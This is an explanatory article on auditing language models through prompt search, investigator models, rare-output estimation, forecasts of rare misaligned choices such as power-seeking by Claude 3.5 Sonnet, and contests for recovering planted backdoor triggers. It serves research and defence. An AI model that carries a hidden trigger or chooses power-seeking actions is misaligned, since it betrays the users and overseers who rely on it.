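Because perplexity is an average, a strange passage in a long text can have little effect on it. Replacing one token with another that is 10,000 times less probable multiplied the perplexity of the four-token sentence by ten. In a 400-token document, the same replacement would raise it by only about 2%, ignoring any effect on later tokens. Perplexities are also hard to compare across lengths, since the first few tokens are harder to predict with so little context.

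Very low perplexity can be as unnatural as very high perplexity. Suppose a prompt consists of a ten-token nonsense phrase that appears ten times. The phrase alone has a perplexity of 10,000, but if the model predicts each repeated token with 90% probability, the whole prompt has a perplexity below 3, far lower than ordinary prose. Such a prompt is the text equivalent of the blank and blurry images that density models rate as most probable.

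Perplexity also depends on the model that computes it and the text that model was trained on. Legal boilerplate may have much lower perplexity than a real user's misspelt question, even though few people would type boilerplate into a chatbot. An auditor interested in what users will type needs a model of users' prompts, which can differ greatly from a model of text in general.

### Searching with a fluency term

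To get more natural prompts, Jones and colleagues added the prompt's average log-probability to their objective, so their method is a penalised search like the one for images. They also chose the opening words of some prompts in advance and kept them fixed. In one of their selected results, the prompt "Oklahoma Senator" led GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to name John Cornyn, who represents Texas. Anyone can check an error like this by asking the model about Oklahoma's senators in a complete sentence. Other prompts, such as "football Cincinnati coach", were still awkward.

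Even a crude restriction on the prompts made the search less successful. Without the fluency term, the search found prompts that made GPT-2 output the names of US senators in 72% of attempts. Many of the nonsensical prompts were lists of capitalised words, so the researchers tried allowing only lower-case tokens, and the rate fell to 55%. On GPT-J, a larger model, it fell from 58% to 41%. However, in a separate test with toxic outputs, the prompts found for GPT-J were more natural than those found for GPT-2, as judged by the probability a third model gave them, even though the search had no fluency term.

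When Jones and colleagues used a neural network to score the toxicity of outputs, the search found non-toxic text that the network scored as toxic. They replaced the network with a simpler score that sums a separate value for each token.

Thompson and colleagues applied a fluency term to feature visualisation, searching for prompts that strongly activate a chosen part of Pythia-12B. The right weight for the term varies between features, so their method tries eight weights at once and keeps the best prompt for each. In one test, they looked for prompts that didn't contain "dog" but made it the most likely next token. The lead in the table is the score (logit) of "dog" minus that of the highest-scoring other token.

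| Prompt | Lead of "dog" | Perplexity | Standard deviations above average text |
|---|---|---|---|
| "animaux can range from those that can quickly startle your" | 0.97 | 91 | 0.7 |
| "canine not running is shown by 1. >The" | 3.24 | 208 | 1.5 |
| "canine not running and shown by 1. >The" | 3.59 | 341 | 1.9 |
| A string of word fragments and code symbols | 4.62 | 18,840 | 5.6 |

The last prompt is about $10^{32}$ times less probable than a typical 12-token passage. Its perplexity is not far below the 50,000 or so expected of tokens drawn at random. The first prompt is well within the normal range, but it also seems unlikely that anyone would write it. A fluency term removes the worst gibberish but doesn't guarantee a sensible sentence.

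Mildly unusual prompts can still be informative. One unit in Pythia-12B responded to "for example" and "i.e.", and the search found that it also responded to the misspelling "exmaple" and, even more strongly, to combinations such as "i.e. for example". A scan of 500 million tokens of real text found no equally fluent passages that activated the unit as strongly. However, with cross-entropy limited to 5, the highest activation found in each of 60 runs ranged from 0 to 8.6, so a single failed search is poor evidence that no fluent prompt strongly activates the unit. At activations below 5, the unit also responded to many unrelated prompts, so the strongest examples didn't show everything it responds to.

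### Training a model to write the prompts

Instead of searching separately for each output, an auditor can train a second model to propose prompts. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, call this second model an investigator. Given an output $y$, it writes a prompt $x$ with probability $\pi(x \mid y)$. If $p$ is the model under audit, training aims to maximise

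$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(y \mid x)\big] + \beta_1 H(\pi) + \beta_2\, \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(x)\big]$$

The first term rewards prompts that produce $y$. The second, the entropy $H$, rewards variety, and the third rewards fluency.

When both weights are 1, Bayes' rule turns this expression into $\log p(y)$ minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between $\pi$ and the posterior $p(x \mid y)$. The best investigator would then be a posterior sampler, like those for images. It would write each prompt as often as it occurs among texts that lead to $y$ under the audited model's distribution.

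With other weights, the best investigator follows a different distribution:

$$\pi(x \mid y) \;\propto\; p(y \mid x)^{1/\beta_1}\; p(x)^{\beta_2/\beta_1}$$

In their main test, Li and colleagues set $\beta_1 = 0.6$ and $\beta_2 = 0.1$, which gives exponents of about 1.67 and 0.17. A prompt that is a million times less probable as text then loses only a factor of 10 in weight, while one that makes $y$ ten times more likely gains a factor of 46. Optimizing this objective is therefore closer to searching for effective prompts than to sampling fairly. However, the investigator starts out as an ordinary language model, which helps keep its prompts readable.

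The first stage of training is closer to posterior sampling. The researchers gave the audited model a million real passages, recorded its continuations, and trained the investigator to predict each passage from its continuation. A perfect investigator would sample from the posterior over real passages given a continuation. But the investigator learns little about outputs that don't appear among those continuations, which may be the ones an auditor cares about most.

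The test used 4,096 continuations that Llama-3.1 8B, an open model, produced from real 64-token passages. After the first stage, the investigator's prompts were on the right topic but often failed to produce the exact text. A second stage, which rewarded more effective prompts, raised the average log-probability score of the target text from −1.23 to −0.92. It also cut the entropy from 0.90 to 0.40, because the investigator had learned to write "repeat after me" followed by the target. Further rounds penalised prompts that earlier versions would have written. Combining all the rounds raised the entropy to 1.43, with an average score of −1.15.

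In another experiment, the investigator tried to make a chat version of the same model support 3,600 common misconceptions. Given 25 attempts at each, it succeeded for 85%, compared with 82% after the first stage alone. A suitable prompt therefore exists for most of the misconceptions, but these figures don't measure how often users would encounter them. Some of the successes are debatable. One prompt was a first-person account of being bitten by a vampire, and the model continued the story. The researchers present this as a hallucination, but a reader might see it as fiction.

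### How often does a rare output occur?

Finding a prompt that produces an output shows that the output is possible, but estimating how often it occurs requires a stated distribution of inputs. In the study mentioned earlier, Wu and Hilton used eight such distributions, including random English words and random hexadecimal characters, with three small models of one, two and four layers. They measured the true probabilities by running each model on $2^{32}$ inputs (about 4.3 billion) from each distribution, then chose 256 output tokens with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. Each estimation method could run the model only $2^{16}$ (65,536) times, so plain sampling would usually find no examples of a chosen token.

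Importance sampling, their most accurate approach, weights inputs drawn from a distribution $q$ that favours the rare output:

$$\Pr(\text{output}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{output occurs}\}\right]$$

If a tenth of the inputs from $q$ produce the output, and each of these is a million times more probable under $q$ than under $p$, the estimate is $0.1 \times 10^{-6} = 10^{-7}$. The weighting converts the results of a targeted search into an estimate of how often the output occurs under $p$, but the search must still find examples.

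Wu and Hilton's main alternative, which needs no examples, splits each of the model's final internal states into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. Uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other, which distorts the estimates. But Wu and Hilton point out that search can be hopeless even where estimation is easy. If a model computed SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function, nobody could feasibly find an input that produces a given output, yet treating the outputs as random would give a good estimate of that output's probability.

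The inputs were unrealistic because the researchers drew each token independently. A sample from the English distribution includes "is invent School not found from cm". The estimates may be accurate for such strings, but they are weak evidence about ordinary prompts. Wu and Hilton suggest using a generative model as the input distribution. The measured probabilities are also noisy for the rarest outputs, because an output with probability $10^{-9}$ would appear only about four times in $2^{32}$ samples.

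Parulekar and Liu point out that, when comparing methods, Wu and Hilton also adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to known true probabilities, which a real auditor would not have. Parulekar and Liu's own evaluation avoids this adjustment by using a loss that stays finite when an estimate is zero. They also describe 2026 work by Angell and colleagues on complete answers, which fixes the question and estimates how often repeated sampling would give a harmful answer.

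*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) instead extrapolates from ordinary testing. It measures each query's elicitation probability $p$, the chance that a sampled answer shows a given behaviour, and estimates how high the largest $p$ will be among many more queries. Extreme-value theory suggests that, for the highest values of $p$, $-\log(-\log p)$ often grows linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries, so the paper fits a line to the ten highest values in a test and extends it.

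For example, suppose the top query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 0.1%, and the top query in 1,000 has 1%. Then $-\log p$ has fallen by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries, the forecast is about 4.6% for the top query in 10,000 and 13% for the top query in 100,000.

One set of experiments used 100,000 model-written system prompts, the background instructions that set a model's role. The researchers measured how likely each prompt was to make Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose a misaligned action, such as seeking power, in multiple-choice scenarios. From tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts with an average error of 0.05, compared with 0.12 for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the values. It was harder to forecast how many prompts would make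 the misaligned choice the more likely one. Those forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 11, compared with more than 10,000 for the simpler method.

These forecasts assume that queries in deployment come from the same distribution as the test queries. The researchers tested them only up to about a thousandfold increase in scale, and multiple-choice answers may not match what a model does in open-ended tasks. Still, the method addresses a question that optimisation cannot. Jones and colleagues note that a search can find cases too rare to come up in practice and miss cases that do.

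### Do searches recover planted triggers?

Contests with planted triggers show whether an optimised string reveals why a model behaves as it does. The organisers train a model to give a particular output after a secret string, the trigger, and entrants try to recover that string. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 contest with 1,000 triggers, ten for each of 100 outputs. Entrants knew all the outputs but had the triggers for only 20 of them.

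The winning team's strings scored 0.987 out of 1 for producing the right outputs, but only 0.167 for resembling the planted triggers. Random sentences similar to the known triggers would have scored between 0.14 and 0.17 for resemblance through accidental overlaps. The planted triggers were often not local optima, so a search that started from one could find a more effective string nearby. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* reviews experiments from this contest and questions whether such methods are suitable for reliable auditing.

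A 2024 contest, described in *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024), had a more encouraging result. Each of five copies of the same language model was trained with a different short string, or trigger, planted in it. One entrant recovered the trigger "ILoveAppleJuice" exactly and another except for its final exclamation mark. The entrant compared the copies' embeddings, because the embeddings of a trigger's tokens tend to change unusually during training. This method requires several copies of a model with different triggers, which an auditor will rarely have. A different team found a string that worked better than "ILoveAppleJuice" on the same copy but shared no tokens with it.

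The contests also differed in how strongly the organisers planted the triggers. In 2024, each trigger appeared in a quarter of the training examples and had to work with any question. Only one submitted string outperformed the planted trigger. A trigger that is close to the best possible string is easier for an optimiser to find.

Later work confirms that many strings can set off the same behaviour. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that alternative trigger words also worked in the models it tested. *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* (Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds a separate step to distinguish real triggers from other strings with similar effects. False alarms were also a persistent problem in TrojAI, a US research programme on hidden triggers, according to *Trojans in Artificial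 Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026).

A newer method looks for traces of the training data instead of optimising a string. Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner (2026) samples text from the suspect model, which may have memorised some of the examples that planted the trigger. It then looks for recurring strings and ranks them by their effect on the model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most, but not all, of six models trained to write insecure code.

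The sampling step can fail when the trigger is a theme instead of a fixed string. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested it on a model whose hidden behaviour depended on prompts that expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 sampled texts related to the trigger, and it was an ordinary question about the fourth book's title, which would not have set off the behaviour.
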